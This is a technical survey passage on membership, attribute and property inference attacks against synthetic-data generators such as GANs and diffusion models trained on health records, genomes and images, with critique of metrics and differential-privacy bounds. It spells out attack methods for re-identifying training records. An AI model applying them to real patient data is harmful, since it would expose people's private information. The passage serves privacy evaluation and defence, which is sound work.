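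In *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022) compared five GANs on the records of 188,743 patients from the University of Washington and 20,499 COVID-19 patients from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They trained each GAN five times on 70% of the patients and kept the three synthetic datasets that best matched how common each feature was in the real data. They also included a baseline that, like IndHist, draws each column independently.

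The attacker in Yan and colleagues' study knows a patient's demographic details and which of the 256 most common diagnoses the patient has, then finds the closest synthetic record and copies all the other diagnoses from it. Yan and colleagues scored the attack by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR, and gave more weight to diagnoses that are harder to predict. The highest score was 0.152, for EMR-WGAN, which also produced the most useful data on most measures. They describe this score as low risk because it falls in the lowest third of the range from 0 to 1.

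That threshold is arbitrary, and the score includes whatever the attacker could have learned from population patterns. All the targets were training patients. Running the same attack on the 30% of patients that Yan and colleagues had held out would have shown how much of the 0.152 came from the targets' membership in the training data.

The independent-column baseline's synthetic records carry no information about how diagnoses go together, so copying a diagnosis from the closest record amounts to guessing at random. If a diagnosis affects 10% of patients, the attacker guesses "yes" for 10% of them, and 10% of those guesses are right. Precision, TPR and F1 are then all 0.1. In the benchmark, WGAN had a lower attribute inference score than this baseline on the Washington data, and medGAN had a lower one on the Vanderbilt data. A GAN can score below random copying if, for instance, it produces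 some diagnoses too rarely.

In Yan and colleagues' membership attack, the attacker named a patient as a member if any synthetic record lay within a fixed distance of the patient's record. The highest F1 was 0.276, again for EMR-WGAN. But 70% of the candidates were members, so naming everyone would have given an F1 of 0.82, and naming a random 17% of the patients would have matched the 0.276. F1 depends on the share of members and on the chosen distance, so this result can't be converted into an AUC or taken as evidence that the risk is low.

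### Estimating the make-up of the training set

Some attackers want to know about the training set as a whole. A competitor might want to know what kinds of customers a company's data covers, and an auditor might want to check whether a developer trained on very few women. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, showed in 2022 that generated samples are often enough to estimate this. The full black-box version has three steps:

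1. The attacker collects samples from the target GAN.
2. A classifier assigns each sample to a group, for example men or women.
3. The attacker takes the share of samples in a group as the estimate of its share in the training data.

For each task, they trained 40 target GANs, with the group's true share set to 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, and drew 20,000 samples from each. The table shows three of the tasks, with the error averaged over the 40 GANs.

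| Training data | GAN | Group | Classifier's accuracy | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 celebrity faces | WGAN-GP | Men | over 95% | 2.4 |
| 10,800 Asian faces | PGGAN | Aged 18 to 20, not 30 to 39 | about 80% | 9.7 |
| 4,200 census records | TGAN | Income over $50,000 | over 86% | 2.9 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would be wrong by 12 points on average, so the estimate for age is only slightly better than that. The classifier is probably a large part of the reason. If it is right 80% of the time for both age groups and the true share is 30%, it will report 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. Over the five shares, this alone produces an average error of 4.8 points. An attacker who knows how often the classifier errs can correct for it:

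$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

Here q is the share the classifier reports, a is the share of the group it correctly identifies, b is the share of other people it wrongly assigns to the group, and p is the corrected estimate.

Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem when they used an off-the-shelf gender classifier on the Asian faces. The training data was 30% men, but the classifier estimated 59% in the GAN's samples and 56% in the real training images. The GAN had reproduced the make-up of its training data quite well, and the classifier was wrong about both sets. An attacker with a more suitable classifier needs no data from the target's own source.

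This kind of leak doesn't require the GAN to memorise anyone. Replacing one man with one woman among 40,000 faces changes the share of men by 0.0025 percentage points, far too little to notice in the samples. A generator that learned its training distribution perfectly, and retained nothing about any individual, would still reveal the share of men, because that share is part of the distribution. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this leak, since it limits the influence of single records. A data holder can hide the share by selecting which samples to release, or by adding records to the training set until the groups have different proportions, though adding records may lower the quality of the data.

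Zhou and colleagues also used the estimated share to improve a membership inference attack. They trained a GAN on 2,048 celebrity faces, 30% of them men, and made the GAN-Leaks attack more likely to label women as members. The AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain comes from the different proportions of men among members and non-members, a difference the membership game normally rules out. If half of the non-members were men, an attacker using only gender to rank every woman above every man would have an AUC of 0.60.

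## Artificial genomes: density ratios, detector networks and the low end of the ROC curve

Attacks that use only the synthetic data tend to flag ordinary people, whether or not the GAN trained on them. In 2023, van Breugel and colleagues proposed DOMIAS, an attack that corrects for this by dividing the density of the synthetic data at the candidate record by the density of reference data at the same point. Olagoke and colleagues replaced the two densities with a single neural network and tested it on artificial genomes. Their AUCs were modest, but they cared more about how many members an attack can find with almost no false alarms.

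### Dividing by the population density

The DOMIAS score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where p_g is the density of the synthetic data and p_ref is the density of the reference data. A score of 1 means that the GAN produces records like x about as often as they occur in the population. A score of 3 means that it produces three times too many, which suggests that it has overfitted to a training record nearby.

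Suppose an attacker has 10,000 synthetic records and 10,000 reference records, and counts how many from each set lie within a fixed distance of each of six candidates.

| Candidate | Synthetic records nearby | Reference records nearby | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, member | 130 | 120 | 1.08 |
| Common, non-member | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Less common, member | 35 | 30 | 1.17 |
| Less common, non-member | 29 | 30 | 0.97 |
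| Rare, member | 6 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Rare, non-member | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Ranking by the synthetic count alone puts the common non-member second and the rare member fifth. The member ranks above the non-member in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Ranking by the ratio puts all three members first, which raises the AUC to 1.

The ratio's accuracy depends on the reference data. If only one reference record lay near the rare non-member, that candidate's ratio would be 2, higher than for two of the three members, and the AUC would fall to 0.78. Small errors in the denominator matter most for rare records, where the correction is also most useful.

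Counting neighbours works only when there are few columns, because almost no records in a wide table are close together. DOMIAS therefore fits one density model to the reference data and another to the synthetic data, then computes the ratio of the two densities at each candidate record. The main version uses a flow, a neural network that learns to transform the data into a bell-shaped distribution whose density has a formula, and a simpler version uses kernel density estimation. If the attacker keeps only the largest term of each kernel estimate, the logarithm of the ratio becomes the calibrated GAN-Leaks score with its sign reversed, so van Breugel and colleagues treat that attack as a special case of DOMIAS.

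### What DOMIAS found

Van Breugel and colleagues ran their main tests on TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, rather than on a GAN. They trained it on the California housing data, which has 20,640 records and eight columns. In the standard set-up, the attacker had 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 reference records, and half of the candidates were members. DOMIAS had a higher AUC than LOGAN, the Monte Carlo attack and both versions of GAN-Leaks, regardless of training set size or training time. All the attacks did worse as the training set grew.

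To find the source of the improvement, they ran the attack with the same density models but without dividing by the population density, and most of the gain disappeared. The flow also helped when there was plenty of data, but the kernel method did better with few reference records.

Van Breugel and colleagues then compared eight generators on the same table, including five GANs: the original design, WGAN-GP, CTGAN, PATE-GAN and ADS-GAN. DOMIAS had the highest AUC against most of them. They plotted these AUCs without printing the values, so the GAN results are better evidence about which attack is stronger than about how much any one GAN leaks. ADS-GAN has a setting that pushes generated records away from the training records. Raising it lowered the AUC and at first improved the data by reducing overfitting, but raising it further distorted the data.

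In a test on 40,300 heart-failure patients, again with TVAE, 86.2% of the 20% of candidates that DOMIAS ranked highest were members, compared with 74.9% for the nearest-sample attack. Half of all candidates were members, so the DOMIAS result corresponds to a point on the ROC curve with a TPR of about 34% at an FPR of 5.5%.

In the same data, a small group of patients took a particular kind of blood-pressure medicine. DOMIAS was much more successful against them than against the patients as a whole. Most of the older attacks wrongly suggested that this group was safer than average, so a hospital that tested its release with one of those would have underestimated the risk to these patients.

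A real attacker may not have good reference data, so van Breugel and colleagues tested two weaker attackers. One had no reference records and knew only the mean and standard deviation of a single column, median income. The other had reference data with the wrong mix of patients. The generator was trained only on people with diabetes, while the attacker's data was not limited to them. The first attacker still did better than one who ignored the population, as did the second when the mismatch was small or moderate.

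Two newer attacks in Ward and colleagues' comparison also use reference data. The Data Plagiarism Index pools the synthetic and reference records, finds the candidate's nearest neighbours and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of reference ones. Gen-LRA adds the candidate to the reference data and measures how much more likely this makes the nearby synthetic records. If the increase is large, the candidate was probably in the training set. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 25.4% of the synthetic datasets.

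### A cheaper method that models only distances

Fitting a flow takes time, and Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, proposed something much simpler. They reduce each candidate to one number, the distance d to the nearest synthetic record. They then fit one smooth curve to the distances of known members and another to those of known non-members, and compute

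$$P(\text{member} \mid d) = \frac{k_{\text{in}}(d)}{k_{\text{in}}(d) + k_{\text{out}}(d)}$$

where k_in and k_out are the heights of the two curves at d.

For CTGAN trained on a hospital dataset, this took 27 seconds on a 20-core processor, after a one-off calculation of the distances that takes 30 to 90 minutes. A shadow-model attack on just ten people took nearly 21 hours on the same hardware. Pathak and colleagues report an average speed-up over shadow models of about 200,000 times. They also say their method needs less computation than DOMIAS, but they give no timings for that comparison.

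But the method gives two candidates at the same distance the same score, however common or rare their records are, so it loses the correction that makes DOMIAS work. It also needs true membership labels, which a data holder has but an attacker doesn't. For attackers, Pathak and colleagues offer a second version that treats the closest candidates as members when fitting the curves. Its probabilities fall steadily as the distance grows, so it ranks candidates exactly as the plain nearest-sample attack does and has the same AUC. Its advantage over older distance attacks is a higher F1 score at some thresholds.

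With true labels, the method classified 75.6% of candidates correctly for CTGAN on hospital records from MIMIC-IV and 84.0% on those from Texas, but only about 50% on a UK census table. The first two results are surprisingly high for training sets of about 80,000 and 460,000 records. On the Texas data, the figure was 97.5% for a simple Bayesian network trained on the same records. If the members and non-members differed for some reason unrelated to training, the method could produce such figures without any memorisation. A data holder can check for such a difference by testing whether a classifier can separate the two groups without using the synthetic data.

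### A network that detects generated records

The attack by Olagoke and colleagues, called the Detector, has three steps:

1. The attacker collects samples from the target GAN and labels them 1, then labels the reference records 0.
2. The attacker trains a neural network to tell the two apart.
3. The attacker runs each candidate through the network. The output, an estimate of the probability that the record came from the GAN, is the membership score.

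All the candidates, both members and non-members, are real records rather than GAN output. The attack relies on members resembling that output slightly more than non-members do.

The best possible detector returns p_g(x) / (p_g(x) + p(x)), where p is the population density. This equals r / (1 + r), where r is the density ratio that DOMIAS uses. The output rises with r, from 0.5 at r = 1 to 0.75 at r = 3, so a perfect detector and a perfect version of DOMIAS would rank everyone in the same order and have the same AUC. They differ in practice because estimating two densities across thousands of columns is very hard, and training a classifier on the same data is usually easier.

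Olagoke and colleagues also built an augmented version whose network takes as input the record, its distances to the nearest synthetic and reference records, and its DOMIAS score.

### The optimality theorem and its assumption

Olagoke and colleagues proved that the Detector is the best possible attack on a simplified GAN. They assume that the GAN's output is a mixture:

$$p_g = \beta\, p + (1 - \beta)\, t$$

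Here t is the distribution that picks a training record at random. With probability β the GAN produces a fresh record from the population, and otherwise it repeats a training record. By the theorem, for any chosen FPR, no attack has a higher TPR than one that applies a threshold to the best possible detector's output.

The proof is short. Take any attack with false positive rate α and true positive rate τ, and run it on the GAN's samples. It flags a share α of the fresh ones and a share τ of the repeated ones, so overall it flags

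$$\beta\alpha + (1 - \beta)\tau$$

With α fixed, the attack that flags the most GAN samples also has the highest TPR. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, thresholding the density ratio flags the most GAN samples at a fixed FPR. Thresholding the detector's output gives the same attack, because the output rises with that ratio.

The assumption is strong. Even if β were 0.99, one sample in a hundred would be an exact copy of a training record, so a million samples would contain about 10,000 copies. Olagoke and colleagues drew at least a million samples from their genome GANs and found none.

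The detectors' accuracy is also evidence against the mixture. Under the mixture, no detector could distinguish the fresh samples from reference records, so none could be right more than 1 − β/2 of the time on an even mix of GAN output and reference records. The detector for the smallest genome dataset was right 97.4% of the time, which would require about 95% of the GAN's output to be copies. The network must instead have learned flaws that set artificial genomes apart from real ones. Such flaws are little help in telling members from non-members, because both have real genomes. This is probably why a nearly perfect detector can be a weak attack.

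A third problem arises when a GAN misrepresents the population. Suppose it produces twice as many genomes of one ancestry as it should. Everyone of that ancestry then has a ratio of about 2, including people who were never in the training set, and ranks above a training-set member of another ancestry whose ratio is 1.2. The ratio measures overproduction, and memorisation is only one cause of it. Olagoke and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They think the theorem explains why the attack beats guessing, and that the attack is probably far from the best possible.

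### Results on artificial genomes

In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a person's DNA was in a study. The US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting access to such statistics, but reversed the decision after scientists protested. Olagoke and colleagues included an updated version of Homer's attack. It compares the synthetic and reference genomes' averages at each position, and gives a high score to a candidate whose genome is closer to the synthetic averages.

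The records consist of single-nucleotide polymorphisms, positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Olagoke and colleagues used 805, 5,000 or 10,000 positions. With the public 1000 Genomes data, they trained each GAN on 3,000 records and gave the attacker 2,008 others as reference data. With dbGaP, a US database, they used 6,500 records for training and 5,508 for reference. Each test used 500 members and 500 non-members, and they averaged the results over 11 runs, training a new GAN each time.

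The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%, so guessing would score 1%. "Original GAN" refers to Goodfellow and colleagues' design.

| Training data and GAN | Positions | Nearest sample | Nearest sample minus nearest reference record | Detector | Augmented Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 Genomes, original GAN | 805 | 1.02% | 7.79% | 1.89% | 5.31% |
| 1000 Genomes, original GAN | 5,000 | 0.88% | 1.36% | 1.52% | 2.00% |
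| 1000 Genomes, original GAN | 10,000 | 1.10% | 1.07% | 1.38% | 1.72% |
| dbGaP, WGAN-GP | 805 | 0.91% | 1.52% | 2.59% | 2.40% |
| dbGaP, WGAN-GP | 5,000 | 0.93% | 1.62% | 2.95% | 6.40% |
| dbGaP, WGAN-GP | 10,000 | 1.42% | 2.07% | 3.26% | 6.07% |

The highest AUC in the genome experiments was 0.66, for the original GAN at 805 positions. It came from the nearest-sample distance attack calibrated with reference records, not from the Detector. Without calibration, the attack did no better than guessing. Calibration raised its TPR from 7% to 29% at an FPR of 10%.

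The distance attack lost its advantage as the number of positions grew, and at 10,000 positions its AUC on the same GAN was below 0.5. The Detector and its augmented version were more consistent. On dbGaP, the augmented version's TPR at 1% FPR rose from 2.4% at 805 positions to more than 6% at the larger sizes. AUCs were lower on dbGaP than on 1000 Genomes, but the attacks still identified many members at low FPRs.

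Olagoke and colleagues summarise the augmented Detector's results as a TPR of up to ten times chance, but their full results include a higher TPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the distance attack on the original GAN found 1.89% of members, 19 times chance.

They also attacked four image GANs trained on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, with 9,000 others as reference data. The AUCs were barely above 0.5, and the best TPRs at low FPRs were two to six times chance. The best attack differed between the two measures. A detector that used features from a pretrained image network had the highest AUC of the three detectors, but mostly did poorly at low FPRs.

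### The case for a low false positive rate

Carlini and colleagues, whose argument Olagoke and colleagues adopt, object to the AUC because an attacker who wants to expose someone needs to be confident about only a few people and can ignore the rest. The AUC gives FPRs above 50%, where the attack wrongly labels most non-members as members, the same weight as the lower FPRs that an attacker might use.

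If a GAN completely exposes 1% of its members and reveals nothing about the others, an attack on it has an AUC of only 0.505. With a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of the non-members, the attack finds all of the exposed members and 0.1% of the rest:

$$\text{TPR} = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.011$$

This is 11 times chance. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 92% of the people the attack flags really are members.

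A second GAN could have the same AUC, 0.505, by leaking a tiny amount about everyone. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same spread, this AUC means that their averages differ by 0.018 standard deviations. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is then 0.106%, which is hardly better than chance, so this GAN puts nobody in serious danger, unlike the first.

### Half a false alarm

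Experiments rarely have enough people to measure an FPR as low as 0.1%. With 500 non-members, that rate would mean half a false alarm, and a single false alarm already gives an FPR of 0.2%. The TPR at 0.1% is therefore the share of members who score above every non-member, so it depends heavily on the score of the single highest-scoring non-member.

This also raises the score expected by chance from 0.1% to about 0.2%, because an attack that ranks people at random places 1/501 of members above all 500 non-members on average. The nearest-sample attack on genomes scored between 0.09% and 0.23% at this false positive rate, which is consistent with chance. The best result, 1.89%, is about nine times chance instead of 19, but still too large to be luck. For an attack at chance, the average over 11 runs would have a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points, or somewhat more because the runs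 draw on the same few thousand people. The strongest genome results are therefore still evidence of a leak, but values such as 0.25% or 0.33% are weak evidence.

The image results are less convincing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, so Olagoke and colleagues' design leaves 1,000 non-members, and an FPR of 0.1% allows one false alarm. Six times chance is a TPR of 0.6%, or six members out of 1,000. An attack that ranked pictures at random would find at least six members before its second false alarm about one time in 16, and there were many combinations of attack and GAN to choose from. One distance attack also had a TPR of 0.6% against all four GANs, with almost identical results at other FPRs. Four different GANs are unlikely to leak the same amount, so the score probably mostly reflected the pictures' distances to the reference data, which don't depend on the GAN.

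TPRs at very low FPRs can also be misleading in larger tests. Pathak and colleagues report TPRs of 0.1 to 1 at an FPR of one in a million for synthetic versions of the UK census table. They had about 85,000 non-members, so a single false alarm would give an FPR of 12 in a million. The distances also took only 7 to 14 different values, and a threshold can't separate people who share a value. For TVAE's version, a statistical test found no difference between the distances of members and non-members, so a threshold that catches a tenth of the members must also flag roughly a tenth of the non-members. The reported figure is probably an artefact of drawing a curve through so few points.

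The AUC uses every pair of a member and a non-member, so it can detect a broad, weak leak that the low end of the curve would miss. With normally distributed scores and 500 people in each group, an AUC of 0.56 is more than three standard errors above chance. But on average only about two of the 500 members would rank above every non-member, compared with one under guessing, and that difference is too small to detect in a single run.

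The position paper *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) argues that accuracy, the AUC, and the TPR and FPR are all insufficient, and calls for a common benchmark with several measures. One of the main concerns is that members and non-members often come from different sources, which raises the AUC even if the model has memorised nothing. Measuring at a low FPR does not solve that problem, since an attack can still recognise the source.

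For a GAN, the AUC is better for showing whether the synthetic data carries any signal at all, and the TPR at a low FPR is better for showing whether some people are badly exposed. A paper that reports that TPR should also give the number of false alarms it is based on. One compromise is to use a higher FPR. The 2025 MIDST contest on synthetic tables ranked its entries by the TPR at an FPR of 10%, where even 500 non-members provide 50 false alarms.

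### Do GANs leak less than diffusion models?

Olagoke and colleagues found less leakage from GANs than earlier papers had reported for other generators, but left open whether GANs are more private or nobody has yet attacked them well enough. The most important comparison is with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training records and generate new records from pure noise.

The highest AUCs for diffusion models, above 0.99, come from Zhang's tests in which the non-members belonged to a different dataset. For a model trained on the celebrity faces in CelebA, for example, the non-members were faces from UTKFace. An attack can score well on such a test by recognising which dataset an image came from. When Zhang took both groups from CelebA, the AUCs fell to about 0.54. Attacks on a GAN-based image generator also scored above 0.90 when the datasets were mismatched, so these tests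 give little reason to think that diffusion models are more vulnerable than GANs.

Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) compared GANs and diffusion models more directly in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*. They trained both kinds of model on MNIST's handwritten digits, with and without differential privacy, and trained 20 shadow models for the attack. In differential privacy, a smaller epsilon means stronger protection.

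| Epsilon | AUC, GAN | AUC, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The diffusion model and the GAN leaked practically the same amount without differential privacy, but the diffusion model leaked more at every setting with it. Part of the gap could reflect quality, since the diffusion model's images were much better. But a second GAN with a more flexible training schedule came close to the diffusion model's quality at an epsilon of 10 (an FID of 18.6 against 14.1, where lower is better), and its AUC was only 0.51.

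Sebag and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let β be the most that the loss on any record can change when the developer leaves one record out of the training set. They prove that an attack's advantage satisfies

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \leq 2\,Q\,L\,\beta$$

where L is how strongly the attack's score responds to the loss, and Q is the highest density of the scores. Their bound on β is larger for diffusion models, because the training loss gives great weight to images with little noise and because training takes more steps. In a GAN, only the discriminator handles the real records, and the generator learns about them indirectly. But a larger upper limit on leakage doesn't prove that more leakage occurs.

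The study attacked the GAN using its discriminator's output and the diffusion model using its denoising loss, with a different statistical method for each. People who receive only synthetic data have neither of these, so the study doesn't test the risk of a data release. It also doesn't compare the two models under the same attack.

For tabular data, Ward and colleagues ran the same attacks on every generator, using only synthetic and reference records. The figures below average the best result that any attack achieved on each synthetic dataset.

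| Generator | Type | AUC | TPR with no false alarms | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.544 | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| ADS-GAN | GAN | 0.546 | 2.9% | 15.4% |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion | 0.548 | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| TabSyn | Diffusion | 0.569 | 4.3% | 18.6% |

Taking the best of many attacks raises all of these numbers, even if no attack does better than chance, and the effect is strongest in the column with no false alarms. A table of 1,000 rows leaves only 100 non-members in this design, so an attack that performs at chance would find about 1% of the members before its first false alarm. The best of ten unrelated attacks of this kind would find about 3%. The comparison between generators is still fair because they all faced the same attacks on the same tables. It shows no difference between the two GANs and TabDDPM. TabSyn leaked more, but it is also usually among the generators that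 produce the best data.

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that later produced stronger attacks on TabDDPM. It drew more than 700 submissions from 71 participants. The targets were diffusion models trained on 20,000 bank transactions, and most single-table entries focused on TabDDPM. At an FPR of 10%, the winning team reached a TPR of 25% with only synthetic data from the target and 46% with access to the model itself. On linked tables, the figures were 23% and 35%, and *MIA-EPT* was the runner-up in the samples-only category with 20%.

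The winners started from a known attack on image diffusion models. According to *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), that attack did hardly better than guessing on tables until they redesigned it. A tester who had tried only the original attack would have wrongly reported that tabular diffusion models were private. Testers could be making the same mistake with GANs today, since most of the attacks that researchers run on them are general-purpose. The contestants also had 30 shadow models for each type of target, far more help than an attacker with only synthetic and reference records would have.

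On genomes, the distance attack on the original GAN and the augmented Detector on WGAN-GP both reached a TPR of about 29% at an FPR of 10%. This is slightly more than the 25% reached on the same measure in the contest, which targeted diffusion models. The data and training sets differed too much for this to show that GANs leak more. Shafieinejad and colleagues say it is unclear whether the leakage they measured is specific to diffusion models.

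The evidence that GANs are safer than diffusion models is strongest for images, where diffusion models have reproduced more of their training data, and for training with differential privacy, where the evidence comes only from handwritten digits. For ordinary tables, the two show little difference when they face the same attacks and produce data of similar quality. An organisation that chose a GAN over a diffusion model for privacy would be relying mainly on fewer people having tried to attack GANs.

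## Limits on the ROC curve: sample size and differential privacy

A measured AUC is only a lower bound on leakage, but data holders would rather know the most that any attack could achieve. Researchers have proved two kinds of upper limit. One depends on the size of the training set and on strong assumptions about how the GAN learns. The other comes from differential privacy, which developers achieve by adding random noise during training, and it holds whatever the attacker knows.

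### An attacker who knows the generated distribution exactly

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) considers an attacker who can draw unlimited samples and therefore knows the exact density of the generated records. The setup is otherwise the usual membership inference game.

Lin and colleagues assume that training picks the GAN's weights θ at random, favouring weights that fit the m training records well:

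$$P(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

Here p_θ is the density of the records that a GAN with weights θ generates, and p is the population density. Chen and colleagues used a similar assumption to justify calibration. By Bayes' rule, the density of a member at x, given the finished GAN, is the population density p(x) times that record's factor, p_θ(x)/p(x). The population density cancels and leaves p_θ(x), so members follow the same distribution as the GAN's own samples. (This step also treats the constant behind the proportionality sign as the same for every training set.)

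The attacker now only has to decide whether the candidate came from p_θ or from p. Let S be the set of records that the attack flags. The TPR is the probability that p_θ gives to S, and the FPR is the probability that p gives to it. The largest gap between the two, over all possible sets S, is called the total variation distance, r. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Therefore

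$$\text{TPR} \leq \min(\text{FPR} + r,\; 1) \qquad \text{AUC} \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + r - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2$$

If the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most r, the highest possible ROC curve starts at height r on the left edge, rises parallel to the diagonal until it reaches the top, and stays there. The AUC is then at most 0.595 for r = 0.1 and 0.875 for r = 0.5.

To bring in the size of the training set, Lin and colleagues show in three steps that r shrinks as m grows:

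1. They measure the distance between the real and generated distributions by the largest difference that any discriminator can produce between its average outputs on the two. An earlier theorem limits this distance to the sum of three errors: the best available generator may not fit the population, training may not find that generator, and the training set is only a sample. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.
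2. They assume that the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is a weighted sum of discriminators. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then at most a constant times the distance from step 1.
3. Pinsker's inequality states that r² is at most half of this divergence. Taking the square root turns 1/√m into 1/m^(1/4).

The theorem in step 1 requires discriminators whose weights and outputs are bounded and whose outputs change only gradually as the weights change. The condition in step 2 is harder to meet. Lin and colleagues cite a result showing that it holds for the densities of any two generators if the generators are invertible and the discriminators have two more layers than the generators. A typical image generator, which turns 100 random numbers into thousands of pixels, is not invertible in this sense.

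The AUC limit falls slowly as the training set grows. When r is small, the limit exceeds 0.5 by about r, so halving the excess takes 16 times as much data. If the other two errors don't vanish, the limit levels off above 0.5.

### What the sample-size limit leaves open

Measured AUCs fall much faster than this limit. In GAN-Leaks, the AUC against PGGAN fell from 0.95 with 1,024 faces to 0.58 with 4,096. If the first value had been at the limit, r would have been 0.68. Four times as much data divides the theoretical r by √2, to 0.48, which still allows an AUC of up to 0.87. The measured drop is consistent with the theory because an attack can do worse than the upper limit, but the two match only in the direction of the change.

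Nobody can yet compute the limit for a real GAN, because it contains unknown errors, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The sampling error does have a formula. It is roughly 40wL/√m, where w is the number of weights in the discriminator, L is how strongly the output responds to them, and m is the number of records. If L and the constant in step 2 are both 1 and the other errors are zero, the limit on r drops below 1 only when m exceeds about 100w². Even a tiny discriminator with 1,000 weights would need more than about 100 million records.

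The genome experiments are also evidence against the assumption that members follow the GAN's distribution. If they did, a detector that separates artificial genomes from real ones would separate members from non-members equally well. Olagoke and colleagues' detector identified artificial genomes almost perfectly but was only a weak membership inference attack. Lin and colleagues themselves think the assumption is unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

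Without it, a small r guarantees nothing. A generator could encode a list of its training records in the millionth decimal place of its output probabilities. Its distribution would be almost identical to the population's, but an attacker who knew the generator's distribution exactly could read the list.

Even if every assumption held, the limit would apply to an average over members. With r = 0.02, the AUC can't exceed 0.52, but an attack could still completely expose one member in fifty.

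### Differential privacy as a limit on the curve

Differential privacy protects each record separately. Let M be the whole procedure that turns a training set into a release, including its random choices. Two training sets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. In the definition given by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

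$$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible releases. With a small ε, changing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The second parameter, δ, permits a small exception to this rule, and developers usually want it to be far below 1/m.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose that D contains a certain person's record and that D′ has someone else's in its place. Let S be the set of releases that lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR:

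$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

For the mirror image, swap D and D′ and let S be the releases that lead the attacker to answer "non-member":

$$1 - \text{FPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

The first inequality limits how steeply the ROC curve can rise from the lower left corner, and the second limits how close it can get to the top before the right-hand edge. Kairouz and colleagues show that, conversely, M is differentially private if both inequalities hold for all neighbours and all attacks. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) explains that a newer version, f-differential privacy, states the guarantee as a limit on the trade-off between the two kinds of error, which sets an upper limit on every attack's ROC curve.

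With δ = 0, the two limits are straight lines. They cross at a TPR of t = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and an FPR of 1 − t. The area under them consists of a triangle of area t(1 − t)/2 and, to its right, a trapezium of area t(1 + t)/2. These add up to t, so

$$\text{AUC} \leq \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

| ε | Highest possible AUC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
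| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 4, the AUC ceiling allows a nearly perfect ranking, but differential privacy still usefully limits attacks at low false positive rates. An attacker who accepts only one false alarm per thousand non-members can find at most 5.5% of the members.

The AUC ceiling, t, can't be lowered without more information about M. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that t is also the highest accuracy an attacker can reach when members and non-members are equally likely, and that an attacker can reach it against some ε-differentially private procedure. One such procedure publishes a single yes or no about whether a person took part, and gives the true answer with probability t.

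*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that, under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the tight upper limit on Stadler and colleagues' advantage, TPR − FPR, is (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the advantage can't exceed 0.46, so everyone's privacy gain is at least 0.54. An older limit in *That which we call private* (2019) allowed an advantage of up to 0.63 for the same ε and δ.

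These limits hold for every person, including outliers, even if the attacker knows all the other records. But they protect one record at a time, so a patient with ten hospital visits in the data has only the protection of 10ε. An ε of 0.5 per visit then allows an AUC of up to 0.993 for that patient. The guarantee also covers only the steps the developer included in M, which is why PATE-GAN's software could leak.

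### The weak guarantee that sampling gives by itself

An ordinary GAN also involves chance, because its developer draws the released records at random. Lin and colleagues asked how much differential privacy this provides without any added noise. Replacing one of m training records moves the training distribution very little, as any discriminator measures it. If training and the choice of generator add only negligible error, the two resulting GANs are also close. Each released record gives the attacker another chance to tell them apart, so the guarantee weakens with the number released, n. For any ε, it holds with a δ of order

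$$\frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{\varepsilon\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})}$$

A data holder who trains on 10,000 patients and releases 10,000 synthetic ones gets a δ of order 1, which gives no protection. Releasing a single synthetic record lowers δ to order 1/m, where m is the number of training records, and Lin and colleagues prove that δ can't be of lower order for very small ε.

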